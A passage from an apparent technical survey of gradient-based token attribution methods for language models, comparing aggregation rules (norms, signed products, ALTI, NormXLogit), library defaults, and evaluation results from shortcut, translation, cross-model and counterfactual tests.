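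Liu and colleagues' token scores are L2 norms of the coordinate-wise products rather than signed sums, which may matter. Up to a constant, Llama's normalisation divides a vector by its length. Making the vector 100 times shorter leaves the result unchanged but makes the gradient 100 times larger. Because rescaling the vector doesn't change the result, the gradient is perpendicular to the vector, and their dot product, which is the signed sum, is zero. The norm of their coordinate-wise product is generally not zero, and it grows with the gradient. A signed sum would therefore remove this part of the distortion. How much would remain in a full model is an open question, since Liu and colleagues report only the norm version.

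### "Gradient times input" is the name of several rules

Bastings and colleagues define gradient times input as the signed dot product $g_t\cdot x_t$. Liu and colleagues define it as $\|g_t\odot x_t\|_2$, which is never negative, where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) test the same L2 norm and a second version that they label a mean, which averages the absolute values of the products. An ordinary mean of the products would rank tokens in the same order as the dot product, but this version doesn't.

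Different aggregation rules can rank the same two tokens in opposite orders. Suppose both tokens have the embedding (1, 1), and their gradients are (2, −2) and (1, 1). The dot products of embedding and gradient are 0 and 2, so the second token ranks first. The L2 norms of the coordinate-wise products are 2.83 and 1.41, and the means of their absolute values are 2 and 1, so the first token ranks first under both rules.

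The unsigned versions measure sensitivity to distortion, like a gradient norm, and don't estimate the effect of removing the token. Suppose a nudge can only rescale the embedding's existing coordinates, changing coordinate $k$ by a fraction $r_k$ of its value. The score then changes by $\sum_k g_{tk}x_{tk}r_k$. If the vector $r$ has length at most $\varepsilon$, the largest possible change is $\varepsilon\|g_t\odot x_t\|_2$. If instead each $|r_k|$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the largest possible change is $\varepsilon\sum_k|g_{tk}x_{tk}|$.

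| Rule | Corresponding nudge | Shows direction of effect | Changes of coordinates that never alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm of gradient | most effective nudge of fixed length | no | rotations |
| L1 norm of gradient | most effective nudge with a limit on each coordinate | no | reordering, sign flips |
| Mean of gradient | equal shift of all coordinates | no | reordering |
| Dot product with embedding | removal to the zero vector | yes | any invertible linear change |
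| L2 norm of coordinate-wise product | most effective rescaling of coordinates, with a limit on the total | no | stretching single coordinates |
| Mean absolute coordinate-wise product | most effective rescaling, with a limit on each coordinate | no | stretching single coordinates |

The shared name affects how to read published comparisons. Liu and colleagues report that their distribution-level scores beat "Input × Gradient" in most of their tests, but both scores are unsigned, so the result does not directly bear on the signed product.

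### The length of a contribution vector

A contribution vector is part of the representation that the model actually computed, so its length measures how much a token put in, rather than how sensitive the output is to it. The idea entered the study of transformers as a correction to attention weights. At position $i$, an attention head outputs

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight on token $j$ and $f$ is the head's linear transformation of that token's vector. Many researchers had treated $\alpha_{ij}$ as the importance of token $j$. But a weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 adds less to the output than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed the norm $\|\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\|_2$ instead.

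"Attention is Not Only a Weight" applied the norm-based measure to BERT on 992 sequences from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads put very large attention weights on the separator token, which marks the end of each text segment, although changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions. The norms explained why. Large weights on separator tokens tended to fall on short transformed vectors, so the products were small. The Spearman correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for separator tokens and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. BERT also gives shorter transformed vectors to common words. Vector length had a correlation of 0.75 with a word's frequency rank, where higher ranks mean rarer words, while attention weight had a correlation of only 0.06.

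A norm suits this finding because the finding is about vectors close to zero. For any output direction $v$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $|v\cdot c_t|\le\|v\|\,\|c_t\|$, so a token whose contribution vector has negligible length cannot add much to any logit. This bound applies to contributions to the final hidden state; later layers could amplify a short vector inside the network. A high norm doesn't establish that a token mattered, because its vector may be perpendicular to $v$ or another token's vector may cancel it.

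### ALTI's distance to the output

Ferrando and colleagues give two reasons why the L2 norm mismeasures contributions inside a layer. They use a later version of the decomposition by Kobayashi's group, which covers the whole attention block, including the normalisation and the connection that carries each token's own vector forward. In this decomposition, the block's output at position $i$ is a sum of parts $T_i(x_j)$, one per token, plus bias terms.

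Vectors at the block's output tend to point the same way, and the average cosine between two random ones is often close to 1. The parts that add up to them point in far more varied directions, especially in the early layers, so a part's length is a poor guide to how much of the output it supplies. The L2 norm also squares every coordinate, so a few coordinates with extremely large values can decide the ranking of the parts.

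Their method, ALTI, scores each part by how close it comes to the finished output. It uses the L1 distance, which adds absolute differences without squaring them:

$$c_{ij}=\frac{\max\big(0,\;\|y_i\|_1-\|y_i-T_i(x_j)\|_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\;\|y_i\|_1-\|y_i-T_i(x_k)\|_1\big)} .$$

Take three parts that sum to $y=(6,2)$, with no bias. The L1 norm of $y$ is 8.

| Part | L2 norm | L1 distance to $y$ | 8 minus distance | ALTI share |
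|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3.16 | 4 | 4 | **0.8** |
| (2, −3) | 3.61 | 9 | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 4) | **4.12** | 7 | 1 | 0.2 |

The L2 norm ranks (3, 1) last of the three parts, while ALTI ranks it first. This part points in exactly the same direction as the output and supplies half of it. The other two are longer mainly because of their second coordinates, which largely cancel when the parts are added.

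Before the cut at zero, each coordinate of a part adds its absolute value to the part's ALTI score if it has the same sign as $y$ and is no larger in magnitude. If the signs differ, it subtracts its absolute value. If the signs match but the part overshoots $y$, it adds the magnitude of $y$ minus the excess, so the 4 in (1, 4) adds nothing against an output of 2. The score before the cut is therefore close to a signed product between the part and the signs of the output, with a penalty for overshooting.

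The penalty and the cut can both hide a token's influence. A part exactly twice as long as the output, with another token cancelling the excess, scores zero. So does every part that pulls away from the output, however strongly, so the score can't distinguish an opposing token from an irrelevant one.

Most of ALTI's advantage in deletion tests comes from replacing the norm with a distance, and less comes from choosing L1 over L2. With BERT on SST2, the predicted class's probability fell by an average of 0.134 using the norm, 0.300 using the L2 distance and 0.317 using the L1 distance. For RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, the corresponding figures were 0.168, 0.230 and 0.269, so the choice of L1 mattered more there.

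ALTI multiplies these layer scores using attention rollout to produce a complete attribution. The result describes how much of each token reaches the final hidden state. The calculation leaves out the classifier applied to that state, and Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that the method therefore can't explain separate classes. For example, a token that supports the label "negative" gets the same score for "positive".

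### NormXLogit, a norm times a class score

Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2025), in *NormXLogit*, combine a norm with a term that does depend on the class. Let $y_t$ be the final hidden state at token $t$'s own position, and let $h_c$ be the model's output head, which turns a hidden state into the logit of class $c$. The score is

$$A_t=\|x_t\|_2\;h_c(y_t).$$

The first factor is based on earlier evidence that rarer and more informative words have embeddings with larger norms. For the second, Abbasi and colleagues apply the head to positions where the model never uses it, since a BERT classifier predicts the label from a single special position and Llama from the last one. They reason that the final state at each position still mostly represents its own token, and that the tokens that mattered most should have final states similar to the one the model used.

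That argument rests on resemblance, not on a derivative or a decomposition. The classifier doesn't read the final states at the other positions, so replacing any of them with random numbers wouldn't change the prediction. The scores also don't sum to the logit. In Llama, where each position receives information only from earlier ones, the first word gets the same score whatever follows it.

Multiplying by a raw logit also means that adding a constant to every class's logit can reorder the tokens, even though it leaves every probability unchanged. Suppose two tokens have logits of 2 and 1 for the predicted class and embedding lengths of 1 and 1.5, so their scores are 2 and 1.5. Raising the head's bias by 3 for every class would change the scores to 5 and 6 without changing the predictions. Using the difference between two logits instead of $h_c$ would avoid this.

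Even so, the method does well when Abbasi and colleagues remove or mask the top-ranked tokens and measure how far the probability of the predicted class falls. The table shows results for Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and BERT, averaged over all the proportions of tokens they removed. The MultiNLI task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the QNLI task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question.

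| Score | SST2, Llama 2 | SST2, BERT | MultiNLI, Llama 2 | MultiNLI, BERT | QNLI, Llama 2 | QNLI, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.256 | 0.245 | 0.421 | 0.361 | 0.284 | 0.273 |
| Best gradient method | 0.236 | 0.367 | 0.448 | 0.466 | 0.353 | 0.364 |
| Embedding norm alone | 0.299 | 0.311 | 0.420 | 0.393 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Class logit alone | 0.341 | 0.364 | 0.518 | 0.566 | 0.378 | 0.394 |
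| NormXLogit | 0.341 | 0.423 | 0.519 | 0.556 | 0.363 | 0.402 |
| DecompX | – | 0.574 | – | 0.585 | – | 0.460 |

The class logit accounts for most of NormXLogit's performance. Multiplying it by the embedding norm clearly helps on SST2 with BERT, but in most other columns it makes little difference or slightly hurts. DecompX remains ahead on all three of these tasks with BERT. A fourth task, rating how similar two sentences are, has no classes to project onto, so Abbasi and colleagues reduced DecompX's vectors with an L2 norm. DecompX then fell behind even the embedding norm alone. On a third model, DeBERTa, Integrated Gradients was marginally ahead of NormXLogit on MultiNLI, at 0.571 against 0.566.

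NormXLogit's lead over gradient methods is hard to interpret because Abbasi and colleagues reduced all their gradient baselines, including gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, with the L1 norm, which discards sign. A token that strongly opposes the predicted class therefore ranks near the top, and removing it raises that class's probability, whereas a good score on the test requires the probability to fall. That may be why the best gradient method did worse than a random order on SST2 with Llama 2. Because NormXLogit's scores are signed, the comparison can't separate the quality of the map from the choice of reduction.

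The embedding norm alone gives a word the same score in every sentence and for every label. Ranking words by it still beat a random order on SST2 with both models, so simply removing rare words can earn a method some credit on deletion tests. When Abbasi and colleagues kept only the top-ranked tokens and deleted the rest, NormXLogit did worse than the gradient methods. They suggest NormXLogit picks out words whose effect depends on their context, which this test removes.

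Its practical advantage is speed. It needs one forward pass and no gradients. For an input of 512 tokens, it took 0.36 seconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for DecompX and 1.79 seconds for Integrated Gradients.

### Defaults in software

Analysts often get their reduction from a library without choosing it. In Inseq (2023), an open-source library for explaining generated text, gradient methods return one number for every embedding coordinate, and the display function reduces these numbers automatically when the user names no rule. Inseq's aggregation functions include seven rules: the mean, maximum, minimum, sum, product, vector norm, and the entry with the largest absolute value. The vector norm is L2 unless the user sets another order.

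Inseq merges several tokens into a span, such as the pieces of one word, by default by taking the score with the largest absolute value and keeping its sign. Three pieces with scores of 3, 3 and −4 therefore give a span score of −4, although they sum to 2. If an L2 norm has already reduced the coordinates, no score is negative, so the default takes the maximum.

A published study must name the aggregation as well as the library for readers to identify its scores. Ferrando and colleagues used the Integrated Gradients and gradient times input implementations in Captum, a general attribution library, and reported each with an L2 norm and with a mean. For BERT on SST2, deleting the tokens that Integrated Gradients ranked highest lowered the predicted probability by 0.223 with the norm and 0.211 with the mean. For RoBERTa, the mean gave the larger drop, 0.231 compared with 0.223 for the norm.

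## Experiments that compared reductions on the same gradients

A fair comparison of two reductions keeps the model, input and gradient fixed and changes only the rule that turns each token's vector into a number. It also needs a way to judge which ranking is right. Researchers have inserted tokens they knew were decisive, checked whether scores are preserved under translation, and measured how much of a text an editor must rewrite before the label changes. Which reduction performs best depends on which of these tests they used.

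### Tokens planted to decide the label

Bastings and colleagues start from a dataset with two labels and add synthetic examples until it is 20% larger. To make one, they copy a random text, insert special tokens that occur nowhere in the original data, and set the label by a rule about those tokens. They use three rules:

- Single token: one special token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- Token in context: the same tokens decide the label, but only if a further special token is also present.
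- Ordered pair: two special tokens appear together, and whichever comes first decides the label.

For the two-token rules, they also insert one of the tokens into some original texts without changing the label, so that the label can't be inferred from that token alone.

They then check that the models learned the rule. On test texts that all contain a shortcut, every model trained on the mixed data was at least 99.7% accurate. Models of the same design trained only on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. Only the planted tokens in those texts predict the label, so a faithful attribution should rank them highest.

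The table gives the fraction of planted tokens that each reduction ranked first (for single tokens) or in the top two (for the other rules). IMDB has full film reviews, about ten times as long as the sentences in SST2, and Toxicity has Wikipedia comments. The LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text word by word and carries a running memory. For BERT, the L1 and L2 norms gave the same figures. The LSTM column shows L2.

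| Dataset and rule | BERT, norm | BERT, mean | BERT, signed product | LSTM, norm | LSTM, signed product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, single | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| SST2, context | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| SST2, ordered | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| IMDB, single | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IMDB, context | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| IMDB, ordered | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
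| Toxicity, single | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Toxicity, context | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Toxicity, ordered | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.88 |

The norm performs best in every comparison on BERT, usually by a factor of two or more, while the signed product performs best or ties for best in eight of nine rows on the LSTM.

The LSTM reversal is smaller than it looks. On Toxicity with a single token, the norm's precision is only 0.37, but the planted token's average rank is 2, so the norm mostly missed by one place. On the two-token rules, a precision near 0.5 usually means that the norm found one planted token and ranked the other far down. On long reviews with the context rule, the signed product did worse than the norm even for the LSTM.

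Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry each vector past a layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy. They didn't test this, and all their figures come from a single training run per model.

In concurrent work, Pezeshkpour and colleagues looked for single-token shortcuts in SST2 using the mean of the gradient and the mean of integrated gradients, and found the shortcut token only 12 to 13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute this to the use of the mean, but that can't be the whole explanation, since their own figure for the mean on that task is about 0.4.

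### Why the signed product did so badly on BERT

The BERT column for the signed product may provide very little evidence about signed products. The normalisation that reduces the mean of BERT's gradients to rounding error also divides by the standard deviation of the coordinates. Rescaling $x_t$, the sum of the word, position and segment embeddings, therefore doesn't change the output, so $g_t\cdot x_t=0$, as with Llama's normalisation. If the analyst takes the gradient with respect to this sum, the signed product is zero for every token of every text, and the software returns rounding error. As with the mean, the errors are largest where the gradients are largest, so the decisive token should rank either first or last, more or less by chance.

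The published figures fit this explanation. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline has exactly the same precision as the signed product in all nine BERT rows, whether Bastings and colleagues explained logits or probabilities and whether they used 100 or 1,000 steps. This match is expected because scaling all the embeddings by a factor $\alpha$ leaves the output unchanged and divides every gradient by $\alpha$, so averaging over the path multiplies all the scores by one common factor. The LSTM has no such normalisation, and its precision differs between the two methods in most rows (0.35 against 0.67 on IMDB with the context rule).

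When the signed product missed the planted token, it mostly ranked that token at or near the bottom of the list. On SST2 with a single token, the precision was 0.29 and the average rank was 17, so the misses must have had an average rank of about 24. The sentences average 20 tokens before BERT splits rare words and adds its markers. On IMDB, the same calculation gives an average rank of about 257 for the misses. The signed product gave strongly negative scores to tokens that had determined the label, so ranking by absolute value would probably have found most of them.

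A signed score can do better on the same model if it compares each token with something other than the zero vector. With BERT's mask token as the baseline, Integrated Gradients found the single planted token 71% of the time on SST2, 99% on IMDB and 69% on Toxicity, but it again did worse than the norm on the two-token rules.

Taking the gradient with respect to the word embedding alone doesn't fix the product. The full embedding is $x_t=w_t+r_t$, where $w_t$ is the word embedding and $r_t$ is the sum of the position and segment embeddings. Since $g_t\cdot x_t=0$, the word's score $g_t\cdot w_t$ equals $-\,g_t\cdot r_t$, the negative of the score for its position and segment.

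### Agreement between translations

Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, use translation to test whether attributions are faithful. A multilingual model should rely on corresponding words in an English sentence and its German translation, so a faithful attribution should give those words similar scores. The models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Zaman and Belinkov compute scores for the English text and its translation, then match the words with alignment software. They add up the scores of all the foreign words matched to each English word, so "8pm" might receive the sum of the scores for "20" and "Uhr". They then calculate the Spearman correlation between the English scores and these transferred scores, averaged over Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French and over two models,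 multilingual BERT and XLM-R.

They also ran a deletion test and compared rankings from an English BERT with words human annotators had highlighted. The scores below are all for explanations of the predicted class. Zaman and Belinkov call the first row a mean, which gives the same ranking as the signed product.

| Score | Correlation across translations | Fall in probability after deletion | Match with human highlights |
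|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, signed | 0.06 | 0.295 | 0.395 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.72 | 0.315 | 0.651 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.57 | 0.316 | 0.653 |
| Embedding, L2 norm | 0.70 | 0.311 | 0.437 |
| Effect of replacing the word with padding | 0.15 | 0.290 | 0.547 |

The first two rows have very different scores on the translation test but nearly the same scores on the deletion test. Across all the methods, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.25 for translation and 0.01 for deletion. Zaman and Belinkov conclude that deletion produces unnatural texts, which add so much noise that they hide the differences between methods. They recommend gradient times input with an L2 norm as the most faithful choice.

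The embedding row is a serious problem for that recommendation. Its score uses no gradient and doesn't depend on the prediction, so a word gets the same score whether the model answers "follows" or "contradicts". Yet the correlation is 0.70, almost as high as the winner's. On multilingual BERT alone the gap is even smaller, 0.699 against 0.707. A score that depends only on which word is present can pass this test because a word and its translation tend to be similarly rare and similarly informative. Zaman and Belinkov start from the principle that an explanation is unfaithful if it changes between similar inputs with similar outputs. That may well be right, but a stable explanation can still be unfaithful.

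The last row supports the same conclusion. Replacing a word with padding and recording the change directly measures how the model reacts, yet this score correlates at only 0.15. Across the whole ranking, every score that depends on the prediction and can be negative has a correlation below 0.28, while every unsigned score has one above 0.55.

Part of this could come from explaining the predicted class. The models are less accurate in the other languages, so they sometimes predict a different label for the translation, and the two sets of signed scores then explain different classes. But when Zaman and Belinkov explained the loss on the correct label, which is the same in every language, the signed product rose only to 0.08. Both models also normalise their embeddings as BERT does, so a signed product computed before normalisation would be as uninformative here as in the shortcut test.

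The gradient norm scores 0.65 against human highlights and the embedding norm scores 0.44, so gradient norms reflect something about the task, not just the word. But highlights, like norms, have no sign, and they record what a person found relevant, which the model may not have used.

The deletion column isn't very informative, because the embedding norm does about as well there as the gradient norm, and the first two rows switch order when the loss is the quantity being explained (0.307 for the signed product, 0.298 for the L2 norm).

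### Agreement between models

Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, computed influence maps for 16 language models from six families on the same 100 documents. For a sample of positions in each document, they took the gradient of the log-probability of the actual next token with respect to every earlier embedding. They reduced each gradient to a number, scaled the numbers for each position to sum to one, and averaged over positions. They then compared the models by Spearman correlation, after removing the effect of token position in the document.

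| Reduction | One model against the average of the others | The same, leaving out its own family | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Gradient times input | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

Against the average map for a different document, both fall to about 0.03, so the agreement concerns the particular text.

Multiplying by the embedding lowered agreement here but raised it from 0.57 to 0.72 in the translation test. One possible reason is that Zaman and Belinkov compared a model with itself, so each word's embedding length was stable and including it made the scores more alike. Separately trained models have different embeddings, so multiplying by them adds differences. Sign is probably not the cause, since numbers scaled to sum to one are most likely magnitudes.

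Agreement between models is better evidence than agreement between translations, but it doesn't establish faithfulness. Maiorca and colleagues prove that two sufficiently smooth models with nearly the same predictions must have similar Jacobian norms, token by token. Among 26 pairs of models that share a tokenizer, pairs with closer logits agreed more on gradient length (the correlation between logit gap and agreement was −0.88). This suggests the maps reflect something the models compute, but some of the agreement may come from properties of the words themselves. For a related map built from attention weights, grammatical role, word form, frequency, predictability and position predicted the shared profile with a correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.88 for a single model's own map. These maps also add up influence over a whole document, so a token that matters for most of a text's predictions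 need not be the one behind a particular answer.

### Rewriting a text until the label flips

BERT and LSTM classifiers are now dated, and BERT's first normalisation makes it a poor model for judging a signed product. Models that generate text one token at a time generally don't have this problem, because their embeddings also bypass the first normalisation. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, compared the reductions on one such model, Gemma-2b, a small open model from Google. They explained a contrast, the model's output for the label it chose minus its output for the runner-up, so both reductions started from the same gradient.

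Their test uses a second language model as an editor. They mask the top 10% of tokens in an attribution and have the editor fill the gaps so that the text fits the runner-up label. If Gemma's prediction doesn't flip, they mask another 10%, stopping at 50%. A better attribution should need less masking. The editor is meant to keep the text natural. On the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, when they deleted the tokens picked by the L1 gradient norm, 20% of the resulting texts were abnormal, meaning that the model gave them a lower probability than 99% of the originals. Replacing those tokens with an unknown-word token raised the share to 97.5%. With the three editors, it was 1 to 8%.

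The figures below are the percentage of tokens masked, averaged over 200 texts per dataset and, for this report, over the three editors. AG-News contains news items in four categories. "Erasure" is the contrastive erasure score from the worked example, which zeroes one embedding at a time.

| Model and dataset | L1 norm | Signed product | Erasure | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, SST2 | 33.5 | 41.0 | 35.2 | 45.0 |
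| Fine-tuned, IMDB | 30.6 | 36.3 | 33.3 | 43.2 |
| Fine-tuned, AG-News | 44.0 | 43.3 | 42.6 | 44.7 |
| Instruction-tuned, SST2 | 41.2 | 43.2 | 41.1 | 44.6 |
| Instruction-tuned, IMDB | 42.8 | 41.6 | 43.2 | 45.8 |
| Instruction-tuned, AG-News | 44.5 | 43.4 | 43.3 | 43.1 |

The L1 norm clearly leads on film reviews when the model is fine-tuned for the task. The L2 norm, not shown, stays within one point of L1. On the instruction-tuned model, which is closer to what people use, the norm leads by only two points on SST2 and trails slightly on IMDB. On news items, no method does much better than choosing tokens at random.

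The test's design may favour norms. The editor can fill the gap with any word, and it selects one that pushes the prediction toward the other label. This replacement is close to the worst-case small change whose effect a gradient norm estimates, whereas the signed product estimates the effect of deleting the word without replacing it.

I think the erasure column is the most informative one on the question of sign, because erasure keeps its sign and directly measures what the signed product estimates. On the fine-tuned model, erasure comes close to the norm and well ahead of the signed product on both sets of reviews, so keeping the sign can't be why the signed product does worse. The more likely cause is the estimate itself, since a gradient describes small changes and zeroing an embedding is a large one.

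### Tests on newer models

Few recent evaluations compare different reductions on the same gradients. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) tests six models and includes gradient times input among its baselines, but not a gradient norm. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the L1 norm of the gradient as its gradient baseline. One can't compare the two reductions across these papers because the models, tasks and scores all differ.

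Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, include "Gradient" and "Input × Gradient" as baselines on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measure the probability of the correct next token after setting the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens to zero, and again after zeroing all the others instead. Their total score is the probability kept with only the top-ranked tokens minus the probability kept without them, in percentage points, so higher is better.

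| Score | Factual completions | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Input × Gradient | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |

On questions about a passage, multiplying the gradient by the input turns a useless ranking into a moderately useful one, the opposite of the BERT result. On the other two tasks, both rankings are close to random. These results are only weak evidence against norms, because "Gradient" can mean either a norm or a bare mean, and a bare mean would give about the same near-random ranking. The intervention also favors the signed product this time, because it zeroes embeddings and the product estimates the effect of that change.

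The way researchers remove tokens can therefore determine which method looks faithful. *ICE* (2026) reports this dependence across seven models and six languages, for both attention and gradient scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes another problem with tests that keep each token with a probability set by its score. A method with larger average scores keeps more of the text, and this alone improves its result. Norms are never negative and signed products often are, so such a test could favour one over the other even if neither ranks the tokens better.

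Current work still draws on advice from the BERT years. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) reduces gradient times input with an L2 norm and cites Atanasova and colleagues' 2020 comparison of methods for text classifiers. *DBR* (2025), a method for training classifiers to ignore shortcuts, picks out shortcut words by the L2 norm of their integrated gradients. The shortcut experiments by Bastings and colleagues give some support to using a norm for that purpose, at least on BERT, but they tested norms of plain gradients, not integrated gradients.

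### Whether a token pushes for or against the output

None of these experiments could have shown that a norm fails to distinguish support from opposition. In the shortcut test, the planted token always supports the label, so a method that ignores sign is not penalized. Bastings and colleagues also planted shortcuts that contradict the rest of the text and got very similar results. Those texts contain words that oppose the prediction, but the score still measures only whether the planted token ranks near the top.

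A test can be designed to detect attributions with the wrong sign. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain the difference between the logits of two verb forms, such as a singular and a plural, which should depend on the verb's subject. One of their measures is the share of positive relevance that falls on the subject. A signed method does badly on this measure if it gives the subject a large negative score. A gradient norm assigns only positive relevance, so the measure can check only whether that relevance falls on the subject.

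On BERT and on a small generative model fine-tuned for sentiment, a large gradient norm is a good sign that a token matters. On instruction-tuned models, choosing tokens by gradient norm beats choosing them at random by a few points at best. A norm has no sign, so only a signed score can show which way a token pushes the prediction. In the one experiment that compared erasing a token with multiplying its gradient by its embedding on a generative model, erasure was usually the better guide.

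## Choosing what the map is projected onto: one class, a contrast, or the whole distribution

An analyst chooses a score to explain, such as one token's logit, its probability, the difference between two tokens' logits, or a summary of all the probabilities. This choice fixes the output direction $v$, and the gradient $g_t=v^{\top}J_t$ reflects only changes along $v$. Norms and signed products both summarize this gradient, so they depend on the score too. In the worked example, changing the score from A's logit to A's logit minus B's moved token 1 from first place to last by signed product.

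### Gradients of a logit, a probability and a contrast

All these scores depend on the input only through the final hidden state $y$. We find $v$ by differentiating the score with respect to $y$.

The logit $z_c=w_c\cdot y$ gives $v=w_c$. The log-probability is

$$\log p_c = z_c-\log\sum_j e^{z_j},$$

and the derivative of the second term is $\bar w=\sum_j p_jw_j$, the average of all the vocabulary rows weighted by their probabilities. The probability's gradient is $p_c$ times the log-probability's gradient. In a contrast between tokens $c$ and $b$ the normalising sum cancels, so a difference between two logits is also the difference between their log-probabilities.

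| Score | Output direction $v$ |
|---|---|
| Logit of $c$ | $w_c$ |
| Log-probability of $c$ | $w_c-\bar w$ |
| Probability of $c$ | $p_c\,(w_c-\bar w)$ |
| $c$ minus $b$ | $w_c-w_b$ |
| Log-odds of group $S$ against group $R$ | $\bar w_S-\bar w_R$ |

In the last row, $\bar w_S$ is the average row within group $S$, weighted by the probabilities of its members.

Because the probabilities sum to one, we can rewrite the log-probability direction as

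$$w_c-\bar w=\sum_{j\neq c}p_j\,(w_c-w_j).$$

Explaining a log-probability therefore means explaining many contrasts at once, with the most weight on the most likely alternatives. Suppose a model can begin its answer with "Sure" (probability 0.45), "Here" (0.45) or "Sorry" (0.10). The direction for "Sure" is 0.45 times its contrast with "Here" plus 0.10 times its contrast with "Sorry", so over four fifths of the weight falls on the choice between two ways of complying. The question of why the model complied fits the group contrast of "Sure" and "Here" against "Sorry", whose direction is $\tfrac12(w_{\text{Sure}}+w_{\text{Here}})-w_{\text{Sorry}}$. In a real vocabulary, words with similar uses often have similar rows, so the contrast between "Sure" and "Here" may be short and distort the attribution less than its weight suggests.

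### Why a raw logit is a weak target

Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so adding any function $g(x)$ of the input to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged. It does change the gradient of each logit, by $\nabla g$, which can be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) make this argument in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* and conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

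In the worked example, let $g$ be four times the first coordinate of token 1's embedding. Adding $g$ to both logits raises them from 2 and 1 to 14 and 13, but the probability of compliance stays at 0.73, and it doesn't change for any other input either. The gradient norms for the logit of A go from 1, 3 and 2 to 5, 3 and 2, so token 1 moves from last place to first. The norms for A minus B are still 3, 1 and 4.

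A language model can contain such a function even if no one added it deliberately. If every row of $W$ includes the same vector $u$, every logit includes the term $u\cdot y$. Every direction in the table except the first is the difference between two rows or averages of rows, so $u$ cancels out.

Logit gradients still often look sensible, and Srinivas and Fleuret propose an explanation. $e^{z_c}$ can be read as an unnormalised joint density of the input and class $c$, which makes softmax an application of Bayes' rule. The logit's gradient then shows how to make the input more typical of the class, rather than how to make the class more likely given the input. To test this, they trained image classifiers so that the implied density matched the data better, and the gradients became more structured and more useful as explanations. Making the match worse had the opposite effect. They also recommend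 scoring deletion tests by the change in probability or accuracy, because a change in one logit reflects the implied density instead of the classifier's decision.

The size of the shared part of the logits depends on training. For a training example with the correct class $c$, the gradient of the loss $-\log p_c$ is $(p_c-1)\,y$ for row $w_c$ and $p_j\,y$ for every other row $w_j$. These gradients sum to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the rows. A new classification head that starts near zero should therefore end with rows that still nearly sum to zero. With two classes, this means $w_A\approx -w_B$, so the contrast is about twice the logit.

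Experiments on classifiers fit this. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) compared contrastive and ordinary attributions on fine-tuned models. Its main results use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a relative of gradient times input with special rules for attention, normalisation and activation functions. On two binary sentiment tasks, the contrastive and ordinary scores had a correlation above 0.99. With more classes, the Spearman correlation depended heavily on the model. The ranges below cover three sizes of each model.

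| Model | Five medical occupations | Eight animal classes |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.88–0.93 | 0.97–0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.70–0.86 |
| T5 | 0.38–0.62 | 0.54–0.79 |

RoBERTa and GPT-2 had new classification heads, whereas T5 generates the label as text, using its whole vocabulary and output weights already shaped by pretraining. A larger component shared across T5's logits would explain its low correlations, although T5 differs from the other two models in other ways. Results from classifiers with a few labels are therefore a poor guide to how much the choice between a logit and a contrast matters in a language model.

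### Logits, log-probabilities and probabilities along a path

Nguyen measured how the choice of explained score changes attributions for OLMoE-1B-7B, a generative mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many expert blocks. The model answered 120 questions from Natural Questions, a public dataset, in at most 16 tokens each. For every answer, Nguyen computed Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline for the chosen token's logit, log-probability and probability, and compared the three resulting rankings of the prompt's tokens.

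| Scores compared | Spearman correlation | Top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

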